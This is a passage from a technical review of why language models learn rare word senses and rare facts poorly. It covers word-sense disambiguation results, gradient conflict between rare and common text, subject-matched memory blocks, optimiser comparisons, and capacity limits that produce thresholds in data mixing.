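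The domain label has to come before the definitions, because a definition that mentions contracts also gives away the domain.

A prediction that is correct for the training mixture can still be wrong for a particular user. For a law firm whose documents are all legal, the right probability for the legal sense, with no other cue, would be 90%, not 3%. The firm could correct for this by telling the model what kind of document it is reading, if the model has learned the legal usage.

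### Reading with little context

Başar and colleagues' experiments on "may" and "must" come close to the first stage of this test. They used GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, and Pythia, with 6.9 billion. For each sense, they averaged the model's internal representations of the word over labelled examples, then assigned each new occurrence to the closer average. One test set contained isolated sentences from parliamentary debates and film subtitles. Another added a preceding sentence to make the meaning clear, which 25 adults had checked.

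| Sense | Share in mostly written text | GPT-2, isolated sentence | GPT-2, clear context | Pythia, isolated sentence | Pythia, clear context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "May", possibility | 83% | 99% | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| "May", permission | 17% | 26% | 97% | 27% | 90% |
| "Must", obligation | 84% | 99% | 97% | 98% | 93% |
| "Must", conclusion | 16% | 8% | 97% | 19% | 93% |

In isolated sentences, GPT-2 and Pythia nearly always chose the sense that is most common in written text. They had learned the rare senses too, since they identified them about as well as the common ones when the context was clear. But both models read from left to right, so their representation of "must" in an isolated sentence depends only on the words before it, perhaps just a name. RoBERTa, which reads the words on both sides, scored between 87% and 99% on all four senses in the same isolated sentences. GPT-2's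 and Pythia's errors there probably came mostly from a lack of evidence in the preceding words.

The two test sets contain different sentences, so context isn't the only difference between them. A better-matched comparison used the recordings of mothers, with and without up to five earlier adult utterances. When "must" expressed a conclusion, adding these utterances raised GPT-2's accuracy from 26% to 75% and Pythia's from 58% to 77%.

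The study's evidence on training domain is weaker. Başar and colleagues took the sense frequencies from earlier corpus studies because nobody has labelled the senses in the models' training data. They also tested small models trained only on about 5 million words of speech to children, expecting the preferences to reverse, but found no consistent reversal. Small models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia behaved much like the ones trained on speech. The researchers suspect these models had seen too few examples to learn the senses at all. So the experiment doesn't show that changing the training domain changes a model's default sense, although that effect follows from the arithmetic.

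### Recognising the domain

Context often makes a word's sense clear by making the topic clear. *BALANCER* (Sumanathilaka, Micallef and Hough, 2026) gives the example of a "shot" delayed by instability in a rocket's ignition sequence, where "shot" means a launch attempt.

Sainz, Lopez de Lacalle and colleagues (2023), in *What do Language Models know about word senses?*, tested how well older models could distinguish word senses by subject matter alone. They gave each sense of a word a domain label, such as biology for the "cell" of an organism and engineering for the "cell" of a battery. They then gave a sentence, followed by statements such as "biology is the domain of cell", to a version of RoBERTa that had been trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, but not on labelled senses. They took the statement the model rated most probable as its answer.

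The best version had an F1 score of 67.8, compared with 38.8 for random guessing. F1 equals accuracy when a system gives one answer to every item. When the statement described the domain of the whole sentence and didn't mention the word, the score was still 66.1. RoBERTa therefore achieved most of its score by identifying what the sentence was about, which corresponds to p(d | x) in the formula. The task is easier than full disambiguation, though, because senses with the same domain label count as one. In one of the domain lists, for example, a battery cell and a cell phone share a label.

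### Learning senses and words from few examples

In 2020, models still did poorly on rare senses, even with plenty of context. Blevins and Zettlemoyer trained a simple classifier on top of BERT, using SemCor's labels. It scored 94.9 when a word had its most frequent sense and 37.0 when it had any other. Their own system also encoded the dictionary definition of each candidate sense, which raised the score on less frequent senses to 52.6 and left the score on the most frequent nearly unchanged at 94.1. A version that balanced the senses during training reached 57.0 on less frequent senses but fell to 89.5 on the most frequent.

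Errors in SemCor's labels seem to have caused part of this weakness. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026), in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, had GPT-5.5 relabel all of SemCor. The new labels differed from the old on 21% of occurrences, and the share of occurrences labelled with WordNet's first-listed sense, normally the most frequent, fell from 73.7% to 68.1%. The researchers then retrained three older systems, including Blevins and Zettlemoyer's, on the new labels and changed nothing else. On human-labelled test sets, accuracy rose by 11.7 to 17.6 points on senses other than the first and fell by 0.5 to 3.3 points on first senses. The original annotators had probably chosen the first sense too often, and the older systems learned to do the same.

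Further training can also strengthen an existing preference for common senses. Sumanathilaka and colleagues fine-tuned small models on labelled senses and tested them on general text and on 42D, a set of 370 rare and domain-specific uses. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 improved from 72.8 to 76.2 on general text but fell from 62.9 to 29.9 on 42D. Qwen3-4B improved by 10 points on general text and lost about half its score on 42D. The researchers blame the uneven distribution of senses in the training data. Gemma had chosen the right sense for most of the rare uses before fine-tuning, so its low score afterwards doesn't mean it never learned them.

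These systems all depend on labelled senses. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) measures what models learn from ordinary pretraining about words they see only a few times. The benchmark covers rare words, not rare senses of common words. A large model wrote correct sentences for pairs of words with similar frequencies in the training text. In a simple version of the task, a cat sleeps on a mat in one sentence and a boat sails on the sea in the other, and swapping "cat" and "boat" makes both wrong. The tested model succeeds when it gives the correct sentence a higher probability than the incorrect one, so guessing scores 50%. To ensure the meaning was learnable, the researchers kept a pair only if the large model could solve it from a single training sentence, with an invented word in place of the rare one.

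They tested 16 models, each with roughly 125 million parameters. Averaged over tests of meaning and grammar, models trained on 10 million words were 21 points less accurate on the rarest words than on the most frequent ones, and models trained on 100 million words were 16 points less accurate. On meaning alone, the drops were 32 and 29 points. The models still did better than chance on words they had seen only once, perhaps because the pieces of a word can hint at its meaning. The choice of model also mattered more for rare words. On the meaning test, the gap between the best and worst models trained on 100 million words was 3.8 times as large for the rarest words as for the most frequent.

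Giving the model one training sentence that contained a word raised accuracy on that word's meaning by about 5 points for words seen one to seven times. The same method made results worse for frequent words, so it is useful mainly for rare ones.

The models in *LongTail-Swap* were trained on only about as much language as a child encounters. A word that occurs once in 100 million words would occur about 59,000 times in a corpus of 5.9 trillion, the size of the Olmo 3 mix if we treat tokens as words. *LongTail-Swap* is therefore good evidence about learning from a handful of examples, but a large model may have seen the same word thousands of times. Algayres and colleagues also found that models trained on the larger of two corpora did better with words that occurred equally often in both, so the rest of the training text helps a model learn a rare word.

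### Large models in 2025 and 2026

The strongest large models now make few errors on standard English tests of word sense. Philippov and colleagues tested 57 models on 4,861 ambiguous words in context, with WordNet's definitions as the options. GPT-5.5 chose the right sense 95.6% of the time, Claude Fable 5 95.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 94.9%, and the differences were not statistically significant. Always choosing the most frequent sense gives 61.6%.

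The most frequent sense is wrong for 38.4% of the items, and GPT-5.5 made errors on 4.4% of all items. Even if all its errors fell on the items with less frequent senses, it would still have been right on at least 88% of those. BERT scored 37% on less frequent senses in an earlier version of much the same test data.

To build the test, the researchers had three lexicographers review 363 items on which versions of GPT-5.5 disagreed with the existing labels, so the corrections could favour large models. The best model still scored 92.1% on the labels from before the review, which by the same calculation means at least 79% on the less frequent senses.

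The standard prompt lists the most frequent sense first, so large models could have been guessing from the order of the options. To test this, Philippov and colleagues shuffled the senses for five models. The first option was then right only 25.2% of the time, but average accuracy fell by only 0.23 points. The models also no longer needed much context. GPT-5.5 scored 94.2% with only the sentence and short definitions, compared with 95.2% when the prompt added surrounding sentences and fuller dictionary entries.

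The models handled a specialised sense well in one of the corrected items, a sentence about American companies and ten auctioned "fields". The older label gave the farmland sense, but the three leading models and all three lexicographers chose the sense that covers oil fields.

Smaller models are much less reliable. Phi 4 Mini scored 64.0%, barely better than always choosing the most frequent sense, and Olmo 3.1 32B scored 74.0%. But Gemma 4 31B, which is about the same size as the Olmo model, scored 93.4%, so size isn't the only thing that matters.

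Most results on rare and technical senses come from weaker models. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) cites an overview by Navigli (2026) that points to persistent failures on infrequent senses. According to Philippov and colleagues, though, earlier studies had hardly tested any models newer than GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. In Sumanathilaka and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o scored 76.8 on the rare and domain-specific uses in 42D. Blevins and Zettlemoyer's system scored 53.2 on the same set.

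Sumanathilaka and colleagues then used a method close to the last stage of the test described earlier. A group of AI agents discarded the senses that clearly didn't fit, searched the web for two example sentences for each remaining sense, and checked that every sense had the same number. With these examples, GPT-4o scored 86.0, making about 40% fewer errors than it did without examples. Examples from SemCor, which covered the senses unevenly, lowered its score to 70.3, below its score without examples. But the web examples may also have made the domain easier to recognise, so the improvement doesn't prove that GPT-4o had failed to learn the rare senses.

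Many of the leading models' remaining errors involve distinctions on which experts disagree. The three leading models averaged 66% on the 307 reviewed items that stayed in the test, and 87% after Philippov and colleagues merged WordNet's senses into broader groups. The three lexicographers all chose the same fine-grained sense on only 35.5% of the items they reviewed, and the same broader group on 63.1%. For example, in a report on a court ruling, two lexicographers read "evidence" in the everyday sense of grounds for belief, and one read it in the legal sense of proof at trial. All three models chose the everyday sense, which is the common reading but not clearly a mistake.

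Choosing from a list is also easier than ordinary reading. A model summarising a contract gets no definitions of "consideration" and no warning that the word is ambiguous, so Philippov and colleagues treat their accuracy figures as an upper limit on what the same models would achieve unaided. The test also can't measure knowledge of technical senses that WordNet lacks. One item asked about "input" in a sentence about an "input field" on a computer screen, but WordNet lists only senses such as a component of production or a signal entering an electronic system. Two of the three lexicographers said no option fitted, and the item was dropped.

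## How training updates neglect rare text

Models learn rare facts and rare word senses less reliably than common ones, and the way training updates their parameters may be part of the reason. Researchers have proposed two mechanisms. First, most updates come from common text, and these may do little for rare text or even make the model worse at it. Second, later updates may overwrite what a model learned from a rare passage before similar text appears again.

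### Gradient descent on a mixture

Training proceeds in steps. At each step, the procedure takes a batch of text, measures the model's loss on it and calculates the gradient, which shows how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. It then moves all the parameters a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

θ_new = θ − η · g

Here θ stands for the parameters, g for the gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets the length of the step.

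The total loss is a weighted sum over domains, so its gradient is too. Suppose rare text makes up a share w_R of the corpus and common text makes up the rest, w_C. The average gradient is then w_R · g_R + w_C · g_C, and a small step changes the loss on rare text by approximately

ΔL_R ≈ −η · (w_R · |g_R|² + w_C · ⟨g_R, g_C⟩)

where |g_R| is the length of the rare text's gradient and ⟨g_R, g_C⟩ is its dot product with the common text's gradient. The dot product depends on the angle between the two, which researchers usually express as a cosine similarity. This is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The table gives the result for a domain with 1% of the corpus, assuming both gradients are equally long.

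| Cosine similarity of rare and common gradients | Fall in the rare domain's loss, relative to a step on rare text alone |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 41% |
| 0 | 1% |
| −0.1 | −9% (the loss rises) |

When the similarity is clearly positive, nearly all of the rare domain's progress comes from common text. At zero, the rare domain improves only through its own 1% of the updates. Even a slight conflict, with a similarity below about −0.01, makes its loss go up.

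Nguyen, Le and colleagues (*FOGO*, 2026) derive this condition in a general form and demonstrate it on images. They trained a classifier on ten classes after removing 90% of the training images from five of them. The gradients of the common and rare classes had a negative cosine similarity throughout training. Early on, steps that helped with the common classes raised the loss on the rare ones by up to 0.10 each. After about 200 steps, once the loss on the common classes had levelled off, the updates began to favour the rare classes. Image classes compete directly, because making one more probable makes the others less so. Domains of text share grammar and much of their vocabulary, so their gradients may conflict much less.

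### Do models underestimate rare text?

In natural language, it is hard to show that a model gives rare text too little probability, because nobody knows the true probability of a sentence. A very low probability for an unusual sentence may be correct.

LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, solved this problem by creating an artificial language. They trained a GPT-2 model from scratch on 1.5 million sentences of web text and used it to define the language, so that they could calculate the true probability of any sentence exactly. They then trained new models on a million sentences generated from this language and tested them on another 500,000. For each test sentence x, they calculated

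error(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_L(x)

where p_M is the new model's probability and p_L is the true one. A negative error means that the model underestimated the sentence.

LeBrun and colleagues tested LSTMs, an older kind of network, and transformers, the kind behind current language models. Both underestimated the probability of most test sentences, and the errors were larger for rarer ones. When the researchers added fresh training sentences, up to a total of 30 million, the errors for most test sentences shrank and then levelled off.

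Any imperfect model must underestimate log probabilities on average over sentences drawn from the language, meaning that the average of log p_M (the model's log probability) minus log p_L (the true one) is negative. The increase in underestimation with rarity is more informative, although sentence length may explain part of it. Log probabilities add up over tokens, so longer sentences are usually less probable, and errors can also accumulate over more tokens. In the paper's examples, "so what's going to happen?" has a log probability of −17.4, while a sentence more than twice as long has one of −41.5.

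LeBrun and colleagues made up to 30 random edits to each test sentence by swapping, deleting, inserting or replacing tokens. The model overestimated the probability of the heavily edited sentences, which were mostly ill-formed, but not of the most common well-formed ones. This supports the claim that models underestimate rare text, but counts against the idea that they do so by giving too much probability to common text.

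The errors also concerned sentences that the models had never seen. After about five passes through the million training sentences, a GPT-2 model gave each of them almost exactly its true probability, however rare it was. So ordinary training can fit rare text if it repeats the text enough. LeBrun and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial language is probably less structured than a natural one, which could affect the results.

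### Gradient consistency

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Once Read is Enough*, examined the updates themselves. They first calculated a main gradient direction for a set of texts X. If J(X) lists the gradients of the model's outputs on those texts, the neural tangent kernel is the table of dot products between them, J(X) · J(X)ᵀ. The kernel's principal eigenvector, u, assigns a weight to each gradient, and the weighted sum gives the main direction, g(X) = u · J(X). The gradient consistency of a subset X′ is the cosine similarity between its main direction and that of the whole dataset:

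GC(X′) = ⟨g(X), g(X′)⟩ / (|g(X)| · |g(X′)|)

The researchers trained a GPT model on Wikipedia and scored each sentence by the average frequency of its tokens. Gradient consistency was 0.8 for sentences with a score of 0.3, 0.4 for those with a score of 0.2, and even lower for rarer sentences. They also tracked gradient consistency during training for text from small Wikipedia domains. It rose at first, then dropped, and stayed below 0.2 after the first 8,000 steps.

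Dong and colleagues attribute the poor learning of rare text to conflict between its gradients and those of common text, but a similarity of 0.4 isn't a conflict. If average gradients behaved like these main directions, a fall from 0.8 to 0.4 would roughly halve the help that rare text gets from common text, and common text would still supply almost all of its progress. The measure also depends on subset size. A group that contains most of the data will almost inevitably resemble the whole dataset, so common text would score higher even if the groups didn't interfere with each other.

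The frequency score is also a rough guide to specialised knowledge. It misses rare senses of common words, such as the legal sense of "consideration", and a single rare drug name barely changes the average for a long sentence. Dong and colleagues found the same pattern when they used the frequencies of two- and three-token sequences. But they also found that the sentences scoring below 0.2 had little in common by subject and often contained misprinted formulas or text in other languages, so some of the text that training neglected at the lowest frequencies was noise.

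### Separate experts for rare text

If common text dominates the updates to shared parameters, rare text should benefit from having some parameters of its own. Dong and colleagues designed a layer to provide them. Each layer of a transformer has an attention module, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward module, which then processes each token's representation separately. In the last two layers of the model, the researchers replaced one of these modules with several alternative copies, known as experts. The method works as follows:

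1. Train an ordinary model for a short warm-up, typically no more than 1% of training, while the gradient consistency of rare text is still rising.
2. Take a sample of text sequences and represent each one by the average of its token representations. Compress these averages and sort them into clusters. Record each cluster's centre and its radius, which is the average distance of its members from the centre.
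3. Make one copy of the module for each cluster.
4. For each new sequence, divide its distance from each centre by that cluster's radius, and send it to the copy with the lowest result. The other copies neither process the sequence nor learn from it.
5. Move the chosen centre slightly towards the new sequence, because the representations drift during training.

This produced one large cluster of varied common text and several small ones on particular subjects, such as Java and network debugging.

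To imitate a long tail, the researchers mixed Wikipedia with legal and medical text, which made up less than 8% of the total. They pretrained all the models on this mixture, then pretrained only the comparison models further, on either medical or legal text. Some of the comparison models were standard mixture-of-experts models, which have several experts but do not choose between them by cluster. The researchers then froze every model and trained a simple classifier on its representations for five tasks. Two tasks were legal, two concerned links between genes and diseases, and one concerned the sentiment of film reviews.

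| Model | Further pretraining | Average accuracy, BERT | Average accuracy, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Medical | 71.07 | 73.57 |
| Ordinary | Legal | 70.87 | 73.53 |
| Standard experts | Medical | 69.58 | 73.91 |
| Standard experts | Legal | 69.82 | 73.86 |
| Cluster-guided attention | None | 73.43 | 74.93 |
| Cluster-guided feed-forward | None | 74.16 | 75.90 |

The cluster-guided feed-forward version beat the best ordinary model by 3.1 points for BERT and 2.3 for GPT. It also beat the models with standard experts, so extra parameters alone probably don't explain the gain.

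It is unclear whether better learning of rare text explains the gap between the new models and the comparison models. Further pretraining damaged some of the comparison models, raising perplexity on the original pretraining text by 24.33 for the medical BERT model and 8.41 for the legal one. The main comparison includes no ordinary model without further pretraining, so part of the gap could come from lower scores for the comparison models rather than higher scores for the new ones.

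Domain knowledge also made very little difference to scores on the tasks. The medical and legal BERT models scored the same on one of the legal tasks, and the legal model slightly outscored the medical one on one of the gene tasks. When Dong and colleagues stopped the further pretraining early, so that both models had forgotten roughly the same amount, each did better in its own domain, but only by 0.8 to 2.8 points.

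The simulated tail was also fairly easy, because its two coherent domains together made up as much as 8% of the text, a far larger share than most specialties have in a web corpus. The largest models had only 330 million parameters. On six tasks from academic, environmental and financial text, the cluster-guided model of that size scored an average of 5.5 points higher than the ordinary model with further pretraining. Most of this gain came from one financial task, on which the cluster-guided model scored 40.11 and the ordinary model 16.83. The average gain on the other five was 2.0 points.

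### Overwriting between exposures

Gradient consistency describes the updates at one moment in training. Researchers have studied what happens to a fact afterwards by inserting new text into a training run and measuring its effect over time.

For *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed the training of partly trained OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They inserted passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, so that the facts could not have appeared in the earlier training data. After each insertion, the probability of the correct completion rose immediately, then declined as training continued on other text. When the researchers repeated a passage ten times, 100 steps apart, the gains accumulated. Exact copies produced larger gains than paraphrases, but those gains faded faster,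 and the two methods ended at a similar level.

The gain faded roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of steps, quickly at first and then more slowly. Chang and colleagues extended the trend to estimate when the gain would be gone, and hypothesized that this interval is a "learnability threshold", which they expect to differ between facts. Under this hypothesis, if a fact comes up at longer intervals than this, the model loses each gain before the next one and never learns the fact, however long it trains. When the researchers cut the batch size from 2,048 sequences to 128, the estimated threshold became dozens of times shorter.

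In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) measured this fading over a much longer run. They repeated the official 50-billion-token midtraining stage of OLMo 2 1B with thousands of new documents inserted. They chose each inserted document by coin flip from a pair matched on source, length and difficulty. Their control was the model that the Allen Institute for AI had already released, which had trained on the same text in the same order without the insertions.

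A single exposure made a document more probable, but most of the effect faded. The share of the peak effect that remained was 68% after 1,000 to 2,000 updates, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. These figures are upper bounds because the first measurement came, on average, about 500 updates after the insertion, when some of the effect had already faded.

Documents inserted early and late in training had nearly the same effect on the finished model. The learning rate fell steadily during the run, so the early documents had a larger effect at first but more time to lose it. Testing only the finished model would have missed this fading.

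Each update in this run covered about 2.1 million tokens. A technical term that makes up one in a million tokens would come up about twice per update, which leaves little time for overwriting. But a fact that appears in ten documents in a corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens would come up once every 590 billion tokens on average, nearly twelve times the length of the whole run. Overwriting is therefore a much bigger problem for individual facts than for a domain's general vocabulary.

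Banaei and colleagues inserted some scientific papers up to 32 times and found that the effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, with no sign of a sharp threshold. It was 0.0232 nats per token for one copy, 0.0396 for two and 0.7258 for 32. Part of each exposure's effect evidently lasted and added to the others. The result comes from one small model, though, and a document can become more probable without the model being able to answer questions about it.

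Related text also helped in this experiment. Most of the inserted text consisted of arXiv papers, and the model improved by 0.0421 nats per token on arXiv papers that the researchers never inserted. Inserting a paper improved the model on that paper by a smaller additional amount, 0.0232 nats per token. Training on similar papers thus seems to have taught the model a lot about papers of this kind, while its knowledge of each paper's details depended on exposure to that paper.

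*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) makes a similar distinction in a very small network, which was trained on 128 facts and then on new ones with some of the old facts mixed in. Including 16 old facts raised the lowest accuracy on the other old facts from 17% to 50%, but their final accuracy only from 54% to 62%. The paper concludes that new training at first disturbs all the old facts together, which repeating a few can counteract. It also erodes each fact separately, and repeating other facts hardly prevents that.

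Reserving parameters for particular text can protect what the model learned from it. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, giving each repeated passage its own set of neurons, active only when the model trained on that passage. Removing these neurons after training shrank the gap in loss between repeated and unseen passages by more than half. The memorised details had collected in the neurons that training on other passages could not change. They wanted to delete memorised text for privacy and copyright reasons, but the same approach could help keep rare knowledge.

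### Memories for related text

In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2026), first released in October 2025, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple combined an ordinary language model, which they call the anchor, with a large bank of extra parameters. The anchor processes every document, while each part of the bank processes only documents on related subjects.

To build the bank, the researchers sorted 3.2 billion web documents into 16 clusters by subject, then repeatedly divided each cluster into 16 smaller ones to get four levels of 16, 256, 4,096 and 65,536 clusters. Each cluster can have its own memory block, a set of extra neurons for the anchor's feed-forward modules. For each document, the system finds the closest cluster at each level and attaches the corresponding blocks. At test time, it uses the text of the question to choose the blocks. The main experiments used only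 the first three levels. With the smallest anchor, which had 160 million parameters, the system attached 18 million parameters at a time from a bank of 4.6 billion.

About one document in 16 updates a given block at the top level, compared with about one in 4,096 at the third level. Deeper blocks therefore get fewer updates, from more similar text. Pouransari and colleagues argue that this protects rare knowledge from being overwritten and leaves the anchor to learn what is common to all documents.

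For comparison, the researchers trained a generic block of the same size as the attached memories on one in 17 documents, regardless of subject. If the clusters are equally large, this gives it the same number of updates as a top-level block. The table shows average accuracy on six tests the researchers class as common knowledge and seven they class as specific knowledge. The models with memories were trained on twice as many tokens as those without, so the generic block is a fairer comparison than the models without memories.

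| Anchor size | Common knowledge: no memory | Common: generic block | Common: matched blocks | Specific knowledge: no memory | Specific: generic block | Specific: matched blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 45.9% | 47.9% | 48.7% | 34.1% | 35.7% | 40.3% |
| 410M | 52.3% | 55.5% | 56.1% | 40.9% | 41.8% | 45.9% |
| 1.4B | 61.2% | 64.4% | 64.5% | 49.7% | 51.3% | 54.9% |

Blocks matched to the subject raised accuracy on specific knowledge by 3.6 to 4.6 points over the generic block, but raised accuracy on common knowledge by less than one point. Training the 410-million-parameter model on twice as much text, without any memory, raised its score on specific knowledge only from 40.9% to 41.1%.

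The category of specific knowledge is loose, since it includes a test of everyday physical reasoning as well as trivia questions. A test on the atomic numbers of the chemical elements shows the effect of rarity more directly. Pouransari and colleagues divided the elements into five groups by how often they appear in the training text. On the rarest group, the 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 17% without memories and 83% with them. In a separate test, they blocked the 410-million-parameter model from using the best-matching sixteenth of its memory bank, and its accuracy across the elements fell from 70% to 20%, so that part of the bank evidently stored much of this knowledge.

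Models can also learn these facts without separate memories. Llama 3.2 1B, an ordinary model from Meta that trained on different data, already got 96.6% of the atomic numbers right. Adding a memory bank did not raise that score, but it did raise the model's accuracy on specific knowledge from 46.6% to 50.5%.

An important confound is that the bank may help simply by providing more storage. The system attaches few parameters at a time, but the whole bank is much larger than the anchor. When Pouransari and colleagues enlarged the bank from 4.6 to 18.7 billion parameters, while attaching almost the same number at once, the smallest model's accuracy on specific knowledge rose from 39.1% to 40.1%.

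Updates from similar text may also not do less damage. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports that, in fine-tuning, new facts cause more forgetting when their subjects have internal representations close to those of facts the model already knows. When the subjects of the new facts were random identifiers, the model's accuracy on old facts fell by at most 4 points, even after a million new facts. When the subjects had meaningful names, forgetting increased sharply. If pretraining works the same way, grouping documents by topic puts the facts most likely to interfere with one another in the same block. The advantage of the deeper blocks would then come from having fewer updates, despite the similarity of those updates.

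### Changing the optimiser

One way to test the explanation without adding storage is to keep the model and data the same but change the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Adam has long been the standard optimiser, and Muon is a newer alternative. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares how well the two learn rare facts.

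Much of a transformer's knowledge is stored in matrices of parameters. The gradient for such a matrix, G, splits into components at right angles to one another, each with a strength s_i:

G = Σ_i s_i · u_i · v_iᵀ

Plain gradient descent changes a weight matrix along each direction of the gradient in proportion to that direction's strength. In Wang and colleagues' analysis, the strengths reflect how often the facts appear, so common facts dominate the update. Muon keeps the directions but sets every strength to 1, so rare facts get steps as large as common ones do.

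Researchers trained a model with 160 million parameters on biographical facts about more than 200,000 invented people, a few of whom appeared very often and most of whom appeared rarely. Every optimiser they tried reached nearly perfect accuracy on the people who appeared often. On the rare ones, plain gradient descent with momentum did badly, Adam did better and Muon did clearly best. Using Muon only for the matrices thought to store facts kept most of the gain.

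The model was the same size each time, so a shortage of storage can't explain these differences. This makes them better evidence than the memory bank results that the updates themselves put rare facts at a disadvantage. Wang and colleagues also proved that Muon learns common and rare facts almost equally well in a simplified one-layer model, assuming the representations of different facts are at right angles. However, the experiment mainly shows that Muon learns rare facts faster, and Adam might catch up with longer training.

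A model that remembers rare items better also may not use them better. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) suggests that models trained with Muon tend to memorise text before they have fully learned its patterns, which could explain Muon's weaker results in fine-tuning on reasoning tasks.

Nguyen and colleagues built an optimiser that records recurring update directions and corrects new updates that conflict with them. In their image experiment, it raised accuracy on both rare and common classes by 2 to 3 points compared with Adam and Muon. They also used it to pretrain a GPT-2 model with 125 million parameters on about 49 billion tokens. The loss fell faster than with Adam or Muon for the first 30,000 steps, but all three optimisers ended at a similar loss. That comparison used the average loss, so it could have missed an improvement in a rare domain.

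## Limited capacity and the share of domain text

Training updates only partly explain why models learn rare text poorly. A model also has a limited capacity, which is how much information about its training data it can store. If the training data contains more information than the model can store, the model has to leave some of it out, so it could fail to learn a domain's facts even if no update ever overwrote them. Researchers have used this idea to predict how large a share of the corpus a domain needs at a given model size.

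### Bits per parameter

To measure capacity, researchers need training data whose information content they know exactly. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, generated short biographies of invented people. Each person has a gender, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, all chosen at random. A choice among n equally likely values carries log₂ n bits, so the choice of one university from 300 carries 8.2 bits. The six attributes together carry 47.6 bits.

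If a value has n possibilities, the amount a model has stored about it is log₂ n minus the remaining loss in bits. A model that has narrowed the 300 universities to three equally likely ones has stored 8.2 − 1.6 = 6.6 bits. Allen-Zhu and Li added up the stored bits for everyone in the dataset, including the bits needed to know the names, and divided the total by the number of parameters.

When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best ratio was at least 2 bits per parameter at every size from 1 million to 500 million parameters, and no model exceeded 2.3, so the amount of information stored grew almost in proportion to model size. At this rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain. With only 100 exposures per fact, the best ratio fell to about 1 bit per parameter.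 Other transformer designs reached about the same limit with 1,000 exposures, and rounding each parameter to 8 bits after training barely reduced capacity.

Estimates of capacity per parameter vary with the definition used. *How much can language models memorize?* puts the capacity of GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits per parameter. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) gives about 2.2 with embedding parameters included and 0.72 without them. An earlier version of the first paper, *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), also found a fixed limit with ordinary text. Once the dataset exceeded a model's capacity, the total memorised stayed constant as the dataset grew, so the amount memorised per document fell.

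Allen-Zhu and Li also tested how other text in the corpus affects the learning of useful facts. They kept the useful biographies at one eighth of the tokens and filled the rest with biographies from a pool of 100 million people, which was so large that the model learned almost nothing about any of them. At 100 exposures, the filler reduced the model's capacity for the useful facts by a factor of 20. More training made up most of the difference, and at 1,000 exposures capacity was only 1.3 times lower than at 100 exposures without the filler. Filler that repeatedly described the same 1,000 people did not reduce capacity.

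At 100 exposures, putting a marker at the start of every useful biography reduced the loss of capacity from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. Allen-Zhu and Li compare the marker to a website's name at the top of each of its pages. The model had no advance information about which marker identified useful text, so it must have learned this during training.

### A threshold in the mixing ratio

Random biographies are unusual training text because a model can gain very little by learning them, whereas almost any improvement in grammar or general knowledge lowers the loss on ordinary web text. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on synthetic biographies mixed with a large corpus of educational web pages. They then gave each model the start of a sentence, such as "Gracie Tessa Howell's birthplace is", and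 counted only exact matches as correct.

The table shows the accuracy of a model with 70 million parameters after training on 32 billion tokens, averaged over three runs. The dataset contained 320,000 biographies, and random guessing would score about 0.4%.

| Biographies' share of training tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.4% |
| 0.20 | 0.4% |
| 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 0.30 | 7.3% |
| 0.35 | 27.5% |
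| 0.40 | 40.4% |
| 0.45 | 58.1% |

The transition was even sharper for a model with 410 million parameters trained on 1.28 million biographies. It still scored no better than guessing at a share of 0.3 but scored about 80% at 0.4. Gu and colleagues found a similar jump when they held the share fixed and increased the size of the model.

A larger share also means more exposures in a run of fixed length, so the models trained at small shares might have needed only longer training. To check this, the researchers trained the 70-million-parameter model on 512 billion tokens at a share of 0.2. Each biography appeared about 3,000 times, and accuracy was still near zero. At a share of 0.45, accuracy had reached 58% after about 450 exposures.

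The biographies would easily have fitted into the model. By Allen-Zhu and Li's counting method, each biography carries about 55 bits, including the name, so all 320,000 carry about 17 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the model could hold 140 million bits.

The number of training steps needed to reach a given accuracy rose very steeply as the share of domain text, r, fell. Above a share of 0.4, it was roughly proportional to 1/r, as expected if only the number of exposures mattered. Below that, it grew much faster. Even an exponential curve fitted to the larger shares predicted less than half the training time needed to reach 40% accuracy at a share of 0.25. So very long training might eventually work at a share of 0.2, but it would be impractical.

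Overwriting between exposures could also produce a threshold, as Chang and colleagues hypothesised. But their estimated threshold depended heavily on batch size, whereas Gu and colleagues saw the same pattern across a fourfold range of batch sizes. The biographies' share of all tokens seemed to matter more than how many of them appeared in each update. This is some evidence for the capacity explanation, although Gu and colleagues tested a narrower range of batch sizes than Chang and colleagues did.

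### Why fixed capacity produces a threshold

Gu and colleagues treat the model as something like a suitcase that is too small for everything its owner would like to pack. Suppose that it can store M bits and that training finds the best use for them. Each bit then goes wherever it lowers the total loss most. The threshold follows in four steps, with loss measured in bits per token:

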